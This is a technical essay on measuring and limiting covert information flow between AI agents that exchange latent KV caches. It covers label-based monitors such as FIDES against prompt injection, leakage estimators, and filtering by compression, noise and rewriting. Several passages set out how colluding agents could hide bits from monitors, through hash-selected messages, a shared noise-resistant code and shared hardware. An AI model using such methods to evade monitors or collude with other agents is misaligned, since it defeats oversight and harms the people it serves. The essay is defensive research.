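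The first layer is a partial exception. It computes keys and values from the current token's embedding before attention has brought in information from other tokens, so its entries for text that the planner only reads do not depend on earlier tokens. The exception does not apply to later layers or to the planner's own notes, whose wording the limit may have affected.

A safe label for the entry at position *t* is therefore the combination of the labels of everything up to that point:

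label(*t*) = label(x₁) ⊕ label(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(xₜ).

The label can only stay the same or become stricter as the text goes on. If the host labelled individual tokens instead of whole documents, it could also release positions 601 to 719, since they come before the figure. That would not help the bidder much, because the strategy comes after the figure.

Under the rule, the host may reuse the entries for the warehouse description only if the planner read the description before the file. Even then, reuse may create an implicit flow if the system shortens its caches by keeping the entries that later positions attended to most. The early entries themselves do not depend on the limit, but the choice of which ones to keep may.

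The strategy is harder to share. The bidder needs positions 1,001 to 1,400, but the monitor blocks them because the bidder is not a permitted reader. If the firm overrides this by adding the bidder to the label, it is already declassifying the entries and trusting the bidder with whatever they contain, possibly including the limit. The bidder can then attend to these entries whenever it writes, so everything it writes takes their label. That label permits only the client, planner and bidder to read the bids, but the seller has to read them too.

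The monitor therefore blocks the first bid, even if the bidder would have opened at the same price without advice. If the bidder passes its cache to the clerk, the monitor also has to block an email containing only "Good morning". If the bidder leaves a note in the shared memory, every agent that reads the note also takes on the label. After a few handoffs, no agent in the group can publish anything unless someone declassifies it.

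The monitor is working correctly when it does this, because a label records what may have influenced a message, whether or not it did. The firm could read a strategy written in text before declassifying it, but the person approving a cache's release cannot see what it contains.

The firm could instead have the planner choose from a list of eight stopping prices drawn up without reference to this client's limit. The message then carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever the planner is trying to do, and the bidder starts from a public context plus that one choice. The firm also has to limit the number of messages, since seven could encode any whole-euro limit up to a million. A choice from a list is no longer a latent message, and conversion to text can serve as a release point in the same way.

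### Labels in agents that use text and tools

Labels already work in agents that communicate in text. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES, a control program that runs between a language model and its tools. It mainly defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's mailbox. FIDES labels messages and tool data by who may read them and whether they come from a trusted source. Nobody can say precisely which parts of its input a model has used, so the model's response takes the combined label of everything in its context, as a late cache entry does.

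Before a tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. A policy may forbid an agent with untrusted text in its context from making a bank transfer, or permit an email only if all its recipients are allowed to read the data in it. The check is ordinary program code, so an attacker cannot get around it with persuasive text.

With this alone, an agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it opened an email from a stranger. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The model sees the variable's name and can pass it to another tool without seeing its contents. If it needs information from the contents, it can ask a second model that has no tools, and it can restrict the form of the answer. For a task such as "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the second model first answers yes or no. It then extracts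 the date and names into another variable, which the first model passes to the calendar tool without seeing the contents. The form of the answer is part of its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email even if it would reject free text.

This gives a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to public places. The choice and order of the agent's tool calls may still reveal something to an observer, and the guarantee does not cover timing. Noninterference would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret, so an agent like the bidder could not bid at all.

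Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, once Costa and colleagues had manually removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The protection thus came from the checks, while hiding data in variables mostly helped the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

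| Share of user tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the plain agent's success rate from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES raised it to 50. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points, and its score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Newer models would probably lose less. Some tasks stay blocked however good the model is, because they require what the policy forbids, such as paying a bill read from an untrusted file.

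Two choices in the experiment limit what someone hosting latent agents can learn from it. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. An operator would have to guess in advance which data an attacker might reach. The runs also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They therefore give little evidence of how much useful work an agent like the bidder can do in public after taking in a secret.

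CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is another defence against prompt injection that tracks information flow. Costa and colleagues describe its planner as working through code and borrowing from an earlier design in which one model plans and a separate model without tools handles untrusted text.

FIDES labels messages and tool data, not tensors, but its rule for combining labels would work unchanged for a KV cache. A variable could hold a cache as easily as an email, so an agent could pass a cache along without attending to it. If the clerk has read the seller's emails and then sends its cache back to the planner, the cache may carry the effect of an instruction hidden in one of them, and a filter that scans text for injections would find nothing. A trust label marking the cache as untrusted would at least let the monitor stop the planner from taking any serious action afterwards. Restricted answers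 would not carry over directly, because a second model would have to read the cache and write a short reply in text.

### Where labels help and where they fail

Labels suit latent messages well because nobody has to interpret the vectors. The host only needs to know that the planner had read the client's file when it computed them. The label stays the same however well the planner hides the figure. Unlike a monitor that looks at content, a label check doesn't have to improve as agents get better at concealment, as long as every message passes through it.

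But the labels are coarse. Caches that agents produce after reading the same confidential file get the same label, even if one contains the whole file in recoverable form and another has almost no trace of it. Text agents can often avoid this problem by keeping a secret in a variable until they need it. An agent usually sends a latent message to share its interpretation of everything it read, and the label is strictest in that case.

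Labels can be made more precise, but they become less certain. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the part of the context that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from that part alone. A host could likewise recompute caches without the confidential file. The more open label would then be correct, because the file was not there when the model computed the cache, but the host would have to do extra computation. Other methods estimate influence from attention weights or by asking a language model to judge it, and a wrong estimate produces a wrong label.

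Coarse labels also create pressure to declassify. If the monitor stops every bid, someone at the firm has to approve each one, and within a day they will probably be approving them without looking. Costa and colleagues raise the same worry, which they call confirmation fatigue, about agents that keep asking their users for permission. An automatic rule avoids this fatigue, but someone still has to write it, and a firm that wants its agents to finish their work has good reason to make it permissive. Mistaken releases are harder to correct afterwards with latent messages, because a reviewer cannot read through a month of released caches to find the one that should have been withheld.

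Labels also depend on someone marking the data correctly. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although the email may have gone to more people since. What a model learned in training has no label. If the firm had fine-tuned the bidder on files from the client's earlier purchases, the bidder might guess the limit quite well from its own weights, and the monitor would have no transfer to stop.

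Finally, a monitor checks only the channels on the list. According to Tom's Hardware's report on OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, agents that OpenAI had isolated from each other for a test exchanged data through shared hardware. An unlisted path is not always serious. Kemmerer recommends measuring how many bits per second a path can carry before deciding whether to block it, add noise or leave it alone. But the planner needs only about 20 bits to reveal the client's limit to the nearest euro, so even a very slow path would be enough during an auction. To rule that out, the firm has to run the planner and the bidder on separate machines, and sending caches between them uses up some of the time that latent messages were meant to save.

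## Estimating how much a latent channel can carry

A message gets the same label whether it contains a faint hint of the price limit or a copy of the client's whole file. If a host could measure how much a message leaks, it could let small leaks pass and reserve manual approval for large ones. Information theory offers several ways to measure this, and they sometimes give different answers about which of two messages is more dangerous.

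### Mutual information, capacity and min-entropy leakage

If a secret S takes the value *s* with probability P(*s*), its Shannon entropy, in bits, is

H(S) = Σₛ P(*s*) log₂(1 / P(*s*)).

A price limit that could equally well be any whole-euro amount up to a million has an entropy of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Someone who sees the message M becomes less uncertain, and H(S | M) is the entropy that remains on average. Mutual information is the reduction:

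I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M).

This is the number to use for asking how much the planner's messages, as it now writes them, reveal about the limit on average.

Capacity describes the channel, whatever the sender currently does with it. Let X be what the sender puts in and Y what the receiver gets out. Then

C = max I(X; Y),

with the maximum taken over all the ways the sender could choose its inputs. Shannon showed that, over long messages, a suitable code can get arbitrarily close to this rate with almost no errors, and that no code can reliably exceed it. Capacity is therefore the number to use for asking how much a sender could transmit if it tried. A planner may reveal nothing about the limit today over a channel with a capacity of thousands of bits.

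Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, asks how likely an observer is to guess the secret in one try. Before seeing the message, the best guess is the likeliest value, which is right with probability V(S) = max P(*s*). Afterwards the chance rises, on average, to

V(S | M) = Σₘ P(*m*) maxₛ P(*s* | *m*).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(S | M) / V(S)), so each bit of it doubles the observer's chance of being right.

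Two of Smith's examples show why the choice of measure matters. Suppose the limit is one of 65,536 equally likely figures, numbered from zero. One planner sends the exact number if it is a multiple of eight and a fixed phrase otherwise. Another always sends the number's last three binary digits.

| | Exact number, one time in eight | Last three digits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
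| Chance of guessing the limit | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

Mutual information ranks the second planner as the worse leaker, although the first gives the limit away completely in one auction out of eight.

Min-entropy leakage also ignores which bits leak. The last three binary digits of the limit are nearly useless to a seller who wants to know roughly how high to push the price, and the first three would be very useful, but both count as 3 bits. Leakage from repeated messages is also hard to add up. The answers to "Is the limit exactly €840,000?" and "Is the limit above €500,000?" each leak one bit by Smith's measure, because each question has two possible answers. But twenty questions of the first kind can rule out only twenty figures, while twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind are enough to find the limit to the euro.

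When a message can take only a few values, the measures all give the same upper bound on the information it carries. The choice among eight stopping prices, for example, carries at most 3 bits. A KV cache can take vastly more values, so the host needs another way to bound how much the cache reveals.

### The size of a cache and the size of a secret

The most obvious estimate is the size of the message. According to Qwen's published configuration, its Qwen3-8B model has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. For every token the cache therefore stores

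36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers,

where the factor of 2 covers keys and values. At 16 bits per number, this comes to 1,179,648 bits. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, so one token of text can carry at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2 bits. By size alone, a cache position holds as much as 68,500 tokens. The planner's cache of 1,400 positions would take up about 206 megabytes, and the same tokens written as text about 3 kilobytes.

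But the model computes the cache from those tokens. If the cache is a deterministic function of the prompt, anyone who has the prompt and the model can recompute it, so the cache contains no information that the prompt lacks. Let X be the prompt, which contains the secret S, and M the cache. Then

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; X) ≤ H(S).

The 206 megabytes can carry at most 20 bits of information about a 20-bit price limit. The latent steps in LatentMAS involve no random choice, so although 80 of them enlarge a Qwen3-8B cache by about 94 million bits, they add no information in Shannon's sense. They may still make existing information easier for the receiver to use.

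The bound is little reassurance when the secret is small, because the whole limit fits in 20 bits, which one line of text could also hold. Latent messages make a bigger difference when the secret is large. The client's file is 400 tokens long, or up to 6,900 bits, so a 50-token strategy could not contain all of it, but a cache of the file could.

The argument also assumes that the sender computes the cache honestly. Compromised software on the planner's side could write arbitrary numbers into the cache, and then its raw size would again limit how much it can carry, at least for an accomplice who can read every bit. For ordinary agents, size is a poor guide even to how useful a cache is. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that compressed caches can match or beat full ones on several benchmarks, and that a receiver may not use what a message contains.

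### Capacity with noise

A channel that carries real numbers without any noise would have unlimited capacity, since one number could encode an entire book in its decimal places. Noise makes the capacity finite. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, quote Shannon's formula for a continuous signal of bandwidth W and power P with independent white Gaussian noise of power N: the capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second. Such a signal is equivalent to 2W separate numbers per second, so each number, or dimension, carries

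C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

When signal and noise are equally strong, each dimension can carry half a bit, so the 73,728 dimensions of one Qwen3-8B cache position can carry 36,864 bits. When the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal, each dimension can carry about 0.007 bits and the position about 529, as much as 31 tokens of text. The noise would have to be about 3,100 times as strong as the signal to reduce the position's capacity to the 17.2 bits of a single token.

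These figures hold only if the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every dimension, and independent of both the signal and the noise elsewhere. The host must also keep the signal's average power below P, and the sender must be able to set every dimension separately, which compromised software could do but an honest model cannot. If only this last assumption fails, the formula still gives an upper limit, because keys and values that depend on each other can carry less than independent ones.

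The formula is useful mainly to a host that deliberately adds noise to reduce capacity. It does not describe an ordinary cache, which has no added noise. Rounding cannot substitute for that noise, because when the model rounds a number to 16 bits, the error depends entirely on the number, and a sender that knows the rounding rule can work around it.

### Treating a whole system as a channel

Capacity is easier to calculate for the side paths around a latent channel. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) models a computer as a state machine driven by its users' inputs. To measure the flow from one user to another, Millen counts the period up to each of the receiver's observations as one use of the channel. The sender's actions in that period are the input, the observation is the output, and the other users' actions affect the channel much as noise does. Millen proved that a sender who satisfies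 noninterference transmits zero bits if the sender's actions are independent of the other users' actions.

In Millen's example, a machine has two states, any action by any user flips it to the other state, and everyone can see the state. Let *q* be the probability that the other users flip it an even number of times between two observations. The capacity is

C = 1 − H(*q*), where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

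If the others do nothing, *q* is 1 and the sender can transmit one bit per observation. If an even and an odd number of flips are equally likely, the capacity is zero. The same machine violates noninterference in both cases.

The same could happen on the server that runs the planner, the bidder and the clerk. The planner might signal to the bidder by whether it has put a particular passage into the shared prefix cache. If the clerk keeps sending the same passage, its requests mask the signal, and a host that measures the channel on a busy afternoon will find little capacity. At night the clerk is idle and the signal gets through. A cautious host would calculate the capacity with the other agents idle, or assume that the receiver knows what the other agents did.

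Millen found the calculation tedious even for this toy machine and expected that methods for real systems would not be easy to develop. A prefix cache or a file lock has few enough relevant states that an estimate is feasible. The cache entries for a single token can take 2<sup>1,179,648</sup> values, which is too many to list, so the host has to run the agents many times and estimate the leak from the results.

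### Learning an estimate from examples

Suppose the host stages a large number of mock auctions and records the secret and the latent message from each. It can then train a neural network *f* to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to mismatched pairs, which combine a secret from one auction with a message from another. MINE, an estimator published in 2018, turns the scores into a lower bound on mutual information:

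I(S; M) ≥ average of *f* over true pairs − ln(average of e^*f* over mismatched pairs).

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula is correct for exact averages, but the host can only estimate them from samples. A mismatched pair that occurs once in a billion draws can score so high that it dominates the second average. If the sample does not include that pair, the estimate comes out too high.

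McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no other estimator can escape this problem without assumptions about the data. Take any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96 per cent the method returns no more than

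2 ln N + 5 nats,

however much information the message really contains. The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Imagine drawing N items from an unknown collection and finding that all of them differ. The collection may be endless, but it may also contain only some multiple of N² items, since repeats would still be unlikely. A method that must not overstate the entropy of the smaller collection cannot report much more than ln N² for the endless one.

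With a million mock auctions, the ceiling is about 47 bits. To guarantee that a cache reveals all 6,900 bits of the client's file, the host would need about 10^1,035 auctions. The original paper on MINE claimed that far fewer samples would be enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. They suggest training one model to predict the secret without the message and another to predict it with the message. Each model's average loss estimates an entropy, and subtracting the second loss from the first estimates how much the message reveals about the secret. This worked better in their experiments, but the estimate may be too high or too low.

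The ceiling applies to methods that work for every distribution. A host can avoid it by inventing the secrets, for example by drawing each mock client's limit at random. It then knows the entropy of the secrets, H(S), exactly and only has to estimate how well a decoder can recover the limit from the message. The host can also measure something that carries less information. Zhang and Emu test whether a latent message reveals if the sender's answer was correct, which is at most one bit. They treat their estimate as a lower bound.

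A high lower bound proves that a channel leaks, but a low one may mean either that the channel is safe or that the network failed to find the code. To show that a leak is small, the host needs an upper bound, which has to come from how the channel works: the number of possible messages, the entropy of the secret, or noise that the host controls.

### Why a dead channel can seem to leak

Capacity estimates can also be wrong when the secret is a single bit. One shortcut is to have a decoder guess the bit from each message and report 1 − H(*a*) as the capacity, where *a* is the share of correct guesses. This formula is correct for a channel that flips each bit with the same known probability. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, which describes a filter for agents' outgoing text, images and audio, Metere (2026) explains why the shortcut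 fails for a channel that the filter has destroyed.

On a dead channel the decoder is right half the time. In *n* trials, however, the measured share will usually be a little above or below one half. Write it as *a* = ½ + ε. Near one half, the binary entropy is approximately

H(½ + ε) ≈ 1 − (2 / ln 2) ε²,

so the estimated capacity is about (2 / ln 2) ε². It is positive whether the decoder was lucky or unlucky, and the errors do not cancel out. For *n* independent guesses that are each right with probability ½, the average of ε² is the variance, 1/(4*n*). The average estimate is therefore

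(2 / ln 2) × 1/(4*n*) = 1 / (2*n* ln 2) ≈ 0.72 / *n* bits.

With 500 trials, a channel that carries no information appears to carry 0.0014 bits per message. If the host multiplies this by 10,000 messages, it would calculate a false leak of 14 bits, which would be enough to convey most of a price limit.

Metere instead estimates mutual information from the table of true and guessed bits, subtracts the standard Miller–Madow correction for small samples, and replaces negative results with zero. For a table with *r* rows and *c* columns, the correction is (*r* − 1)(*c* − 1) / (2*n* ln 2), which for a two-by-two table is the 0.72/*n* derived above. If the filter makes the decoder give the same answer every time, the estimate is exactly zero. If the decoder's answers are random but still vary, replacing negative results with zero brings back about half of the bias. The estimate is then positive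 in roughly a third of tests and averages about 0.35/*n*. A host that wants to add up many small leaks should keep the negative values.

A small estimate can also hide a leak that matters. If a decoder is truly right 52.2 per cent of the time, the channel carries 0.0014 bits per message, the same amount that a channel carrying nothing seems to carry in a test of 500 trials. But if the sender repeats one bit across 10,000 messages, the receiver can recover it by majority vote with an error rate of a few in a million. Each test also covers only particular codes. Metere built fifteen encoders with matching decoders, and a score of zero for those is little evidence that a sixteenth would also fail.

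### A private bit in ordinary messages

Pandey and colleagues, whose proof about passive monitors appears in the discussion of noninterference, made the most direct measurements of how much an innocent-looking message can reveal. They used text messages, but their method would work with latent ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read 64 invented incident reports and wrote a short message about each. A fixed program then used the message to choose one of 16 routes for handling the incident. The reports also contained administrative details that the receiver did not need, and one bit of these details was the secret.

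To leak the bit, the sender wrote up to 16 ordinary messages and computed a cryptographic hash of each, a string of bits derived from the text. It sent the first message whose hash ended in the secret bit, or a fresh message if none did. If each message matches with probability ½, a sender with *k* candidates and the fallback should transmit the bit correctly with probability 1 − 2^−(*k*+1). The results over 8,192 test rounds were close to this.

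| Candidates | Secret bit recovered | Estimated leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 87.0% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 96.5% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.00 |

With 16 candidates, the program still chose the right route 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for an honest sender. Because Pandey and colleagues knew the secrets, they could also calculate a lower bound on the leak. With no errors in 8,192 rounds, the leak was at least 0.995 bits at 95 per cent confidence.

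Monitors that saw the messages but not the secret bit were then scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors scored between 0.49 and 0.50 when they used structure, characters or how surprising the text was. A monitor given the selection rule reached 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. A more careful sender, which kept the mix of messages for each route almost the same as an honest sender's, reduced the batch score to 0.540 and still got the bit across 97.7 per cent of the time.

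More data would not help such a monitor. In a simplified version with 16 equally likely routes, an honest sender's messages reveal only the 4 bits that specify the route, while a dishonest sender's reveal 5. The routes, messages and actions have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the monitor can only narrow the size of the leak to a range.

A host that runs the planner has an advantage, because it can store each latent message beside the file that the planner had read. In the experiment, a check given the true bit and the code separated batches of 16 perfectly. Without the code, the stored pairs may be less useful. A neural estimator would probably detect nothing, since hash bits look random unless the hash is computed. The choice of decoder also mattered for honest messages. The hash decoder gave an estimate of 0.0028 bits, and sampling bias alone would produce about half of that.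 An estimate based on the model's own probabilities gave 0.26 bits. The honest model was instructed not to mention the administrative details, but 18.8 per cent of its messages did.

Pandey and colleagues obtained an upper bound by replacing each message with one of 17 fixed strings, one for each of the 16 routes and one for a rejection. The decoder's success fell to 49.95 per cent, and no decoder could have learned more than about 0.028 bits from the strings beyond the route. The bound is twice the share of incidents that the sender misrouted, so a sender could leak more than this only by misrouting more incidents.

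### Slow channels and short messages

Even with a reliable estimate, the host must decide how much capacity is too much. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 security standard, included rough thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could be expensive and slow the system down. Under the guideline, a system should, where possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

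These thresholds suit large archives of classified files. At one bit per second, copying the client's 6,900-bit file would take nearly two hours, but sending the price limit would take only 20 seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, which is too slow to call for auditing, the price limit would leak in under three and a half minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang argue that no threshold on capacity can solve this, because capacity is a long-run rate. They imagine an error-free channel whose first bit takes one clock tick, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the rate *n* / (2^*n* − 1) approaches zero as *n* grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks. With one-millisecond ticks, it delivers the 20-bit price limit in about 17 minutes. A channel that sends 100 bits without error in its first tick and only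 noise after that also has zero capacity.

A small message criterion can be used alongside capacity. The system's owner decides what short leak to tolerate by setting three numbers: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes and the fidelity with which it arrives. The owner can tighten these values as the data become more sensitive.

In the auction, the tolerable message length may be zero. Suppose someone working for a rival buyer has tampered with both agents so that they share a code in which one bit in the planner's cache means "bid low". The bidder then drops out early and the rival gets the warehouse. If the auction lasts two hours, the channel has carried about 0.00014 bits per second, roughly 1/700 of the rate at which the Orange Book recommends auditing. The bit need not depend on the client's file, so the client could lose the auction even if a perfect measurement found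 no leakage about the price limit.

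## Limiting the channel by compression, noise or conversion to text

A host that cannot reliably measure a leak may still be able to reduce it by changing every message before it reaches the receiver. The host can shorten the planner's cache, add noise to it, restrict the forms it can take, or replace it with text. It can do any of this without knowing the price limit.

### The data processing inequality

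Let S be the price limit, M the cache that the planner sends, and M′ what the host passes on. If the host computes M′ from M alone, perhaps with random numbers of its own, then

I(S; M′) ≤ I(S; M).

Someone who has M learns nothing more about S from M′, so M and M′ together carry exactly I(S; M) of information about S. The pair carries at least as much as M′ alone, so I(S; M′) cannot exceed I(S; M). Even a badly designed filter therefore cannot increase the leak, as measured by mutual information.

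The inequality does not guarantee a reduction, though. A filter could delete half the cache and leave all 20 bits of the limit. The inequality also ignores how easily a receiver can use the information. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that encrypting a text can make it useless to a reader with limited computing power without removing any information. They therefore measure information by how much it helps a given class of readers. By that measure, processing can make a leak worse. For example, if the host translates a cache into plain English, a bidder that could not find the limit in the cache may now be able to read it.

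### Keeping fewer positions or layers

*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, from April 2026, shortens the caches that LatentMAS passes on. The tests used a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, with 40 latent steps before each handoff. The method ranks the prompt's positions by how much attention they received from those steps. It keeps the top 32, which is 10 to 20 per cent of the prompt positions, and one version chooses them separately for each attention head. It passes on entries inherited from earlier agents and those from the latent steps unchanged. Each handoff shrinks from 290 megabytes to about 61.

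The method also restores some of the deleted information by taking the part of the deleted values that the kept values cannot represent, averaging it, and adding the result to every kept value. This helps accuracy but can make information-flow labels wrong. Suppose the planner reads the public description of the warehouse and then the client's file, and the compressor deletes the file's entries. The kept entries for the description now contain information from the file, so they need the confidential label even though they were safe to release before compression.

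*Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) describes a much milder method, SelectKV, which drops about 10 per cent of the positions. It gives priority to positions that resemble the sender's final state or differ from their neighbours. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to condense the latent steps of three senders, 120 vectors in all, into 64 vectors that go in front of the receiver's prompt.

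| Method | What the receiver gets | Benchmarks | Accuracy, compared with passing on full caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* | 10–20% of prompt positions, all latent steps | Nine, in maths, expert questions, common sense and code | Average of 69.6% against 70.9%, leaving out two sets of only 30 problems |
| SelectKV | About 90% of positions | Six, with 100 questions each | Equal on two, one point lower on three, six points lower on a coding test |
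| LatCom | 64 vectors | Seven | Average of 76.3% against 75.9% with Qwen3-4B |

All three were built for efficiency. They preserved accuracy on benchmarks that contained no secret, so the scores don't measure whether they removed unwanted content. The scores are weak evidence even that useful content survived, because the last agent also saw the question. In the April study, that agent was prompted to ignore the latent information if it was not helpful. In a related test by Liao and colleagues on 100 medical questions with Qwen3.5-9B, the final agent scored 88 per cent with everything the earlier agents had passed on and 90 per cent with nothing from them.

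The rules for choosing what to keep may even favour a payload. If the planner reasons about "840,000", its latent steps probably attend to those positions, so the April method is likely to keep them. SelectKV favours unusual entries, which could protect a code that stands out from its surroundings. LatCom's training rewards whatever helps the receiver answer correctly, and the price limit would help the bidder. There is also plenty of room left, since 61 megabytes is about 490 million bits. LatCom's accuracy on grade-school maths did not fall clearly until Zhang and colleagues cut the 64 vectors to eight, when it dropped from 89.8 to 80.2 per cent. Eight vectors of a few thousand numbers each can still hold hundreds of thousands of bits.

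Sending fewer layers has a similar weakness. The model computes entries for the price at every layer, so deleting some layers leaves its entries in the others. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, facts known only to the sender still partly reached the receiver through the subset of layers that KVComm sent. Deleting entries can also ruin the message. When Liao and colleagues kept the same number of positions but chose only the most recent ones, accuracy on medical questions fell from 62 to 11 per cent.

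*LCGuard*, by contrast, is trained to remove private information. One network is trained to reconstruct an agent's private input from the shared cache, and another to alter the cache so that the reconstruction fails but the task still succeeds. With four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark, this cut the leakage score from 0.58 to 0.20 and the share of successful attacks from 87 to 22 per cent, while the task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. A rival method in the same test had a slightly lower leakage score, 0.18, but 85 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. A low score against one attack is therefore poor evidence about another, and a decoder that *LCGuard* was not trained against might recover more.

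### Rounding the numbers

The host can keep every position but store each number less precisely. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* also tested this with Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's cache has 73,728 numbers per position, the same as Qwen3-8B's in the calculation above.

| Bits per number | Most that one position can carry | Equivalent in text tokens | Average change in accuracy |
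|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,179,648 bits | 68,500 | – |
| 8 | 589,824 bits | 34,300 | −0.85 points |
| 4 | 294,912 bits | 17,100 | −1.45 points |
| 1 | 73,728 bits | 4,300 | Not tested |

At four bits, the score on one of the coding tests drops by 6.7 points, which the average does not show. The position can still carry up to 17,000 tokens of text.

A payload survives rounding if it uses differences larger than the rounding step. Metere encountered this problem in images, where the classic method hides data in the lowest bit of each colour value. A filter that erases only that bit fails once the sender uses the next one up. Metere therefore rounds each colour value to 64 levels, which destroys both bits. The filter can limit, but not remove, a code carried in the average brightness of a series of images, because removing the code would ruin the images. The large features of a vector are similarly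 hard to clean by rounding, because the receiver needs them.

### Adding noise

Suppose agents exchange hidden states with 4,096 entries each, and the host wants each one to carry no more than a token of text, about 17.2 bits. By the Gaussian formula, the signal-to-noise ratio *r* must satisfy

4,096 × ½ log₂(1 + *r*) = 17.2, so *r* = 2^(34.4 / 4,096) − 1 ≈ 0.0058.

The noise then has about 171 times the power of the signal. A typical noise entry is 13 times as large as a typical entry of the original vector.

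Noise this strong would probably destroy an honest message, because a hidden state represents many things at once. Suppose that "stop if nobody else bids" is one direction in the vector and accounts for 1 per cent of its power. A receiver that measured exactly this direction would find a signal half the size of the noise's standard deviation and get its sign right only 69 per cent of the time. In an extreme case, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* replaced whole caches with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance, and the receiver's accuracy collapsed. Weaker noise would do less damage but leave the channel more capacity.

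Agents that share a code can get a message through noise far more reliably than honest ones, because they can put all the signal power into a single direction. For example, the planner could send a vector **v** for "bid low" and −**v** for "bid as planned". The bidder multiplies each entry it receives by the corresponding entry of **v** and adds up the products. The signal accumulates over all 4,096 entries while the noise partly cancels, so the total lies on average 4.9 standard deviations from zero. The bidder would misread the bit about once in two million messages. Noise strong enough to ruin the bidding strategy would therefore almost never corrupt this bit, so the host needs a small-message criterion as well as a limit on capacity.

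The Gaussian formula's conditions apply here too, so the host has to cap each vector's power and add fresh noise that the receiver cannot predict. If the planner sends the same vector 171 times, the receiver can average the copies, which makes signal and noise about equally strong. The limit of 17.2 bits applies to each vector, so 80 vectors can carry nearly 1,400 bits.

### A learned discrete code

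The host can also permit only certain vectors. In vector quantisation, a network learns a codebook of, say, 1,024 vectors from examples of the agents' work. For each vector the sender produces, the host finds the nearest codebook entry and passes on only its number, which the receiver uses to look up the vector. Each entry then carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whatever the sender intends, and a message of 16 entries carries at most 160. LatCom's 64 vectors have no such limit, because each can take any value.

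The agents can't convey distinctions finer than the codebook allows, and the developer has to train a new codebook when the models change. The choice of entries can still carry a payload, and two entries are enough to encode any whole-euro limit up to a million. But the bound is firm, and the host can log the numbers, count them and look for patterns. Nobody wrote the entries, so analysts have to infer their meanings from how the agents use them. The list of eight stopping prices is also a discrete code, but people chose its entries and can read them.

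### The active warden

In 1984 Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden inspects. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden rewrites them to keep their ordinary meaning but remove any code in the choice of words.

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested such a warden on 104 model-written answers that each hid a message in the choice between synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented the receiver from recovering the whole message in 103 cases. When the warden rewrote only answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, it prevented full recovery in only one case, because the detector missed most of the answers. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led the warden to alter 35 of 104 answers that hid no message. Dimgba and Williams caution that a receiver who cannot recover the whole message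 may still learn part of it.

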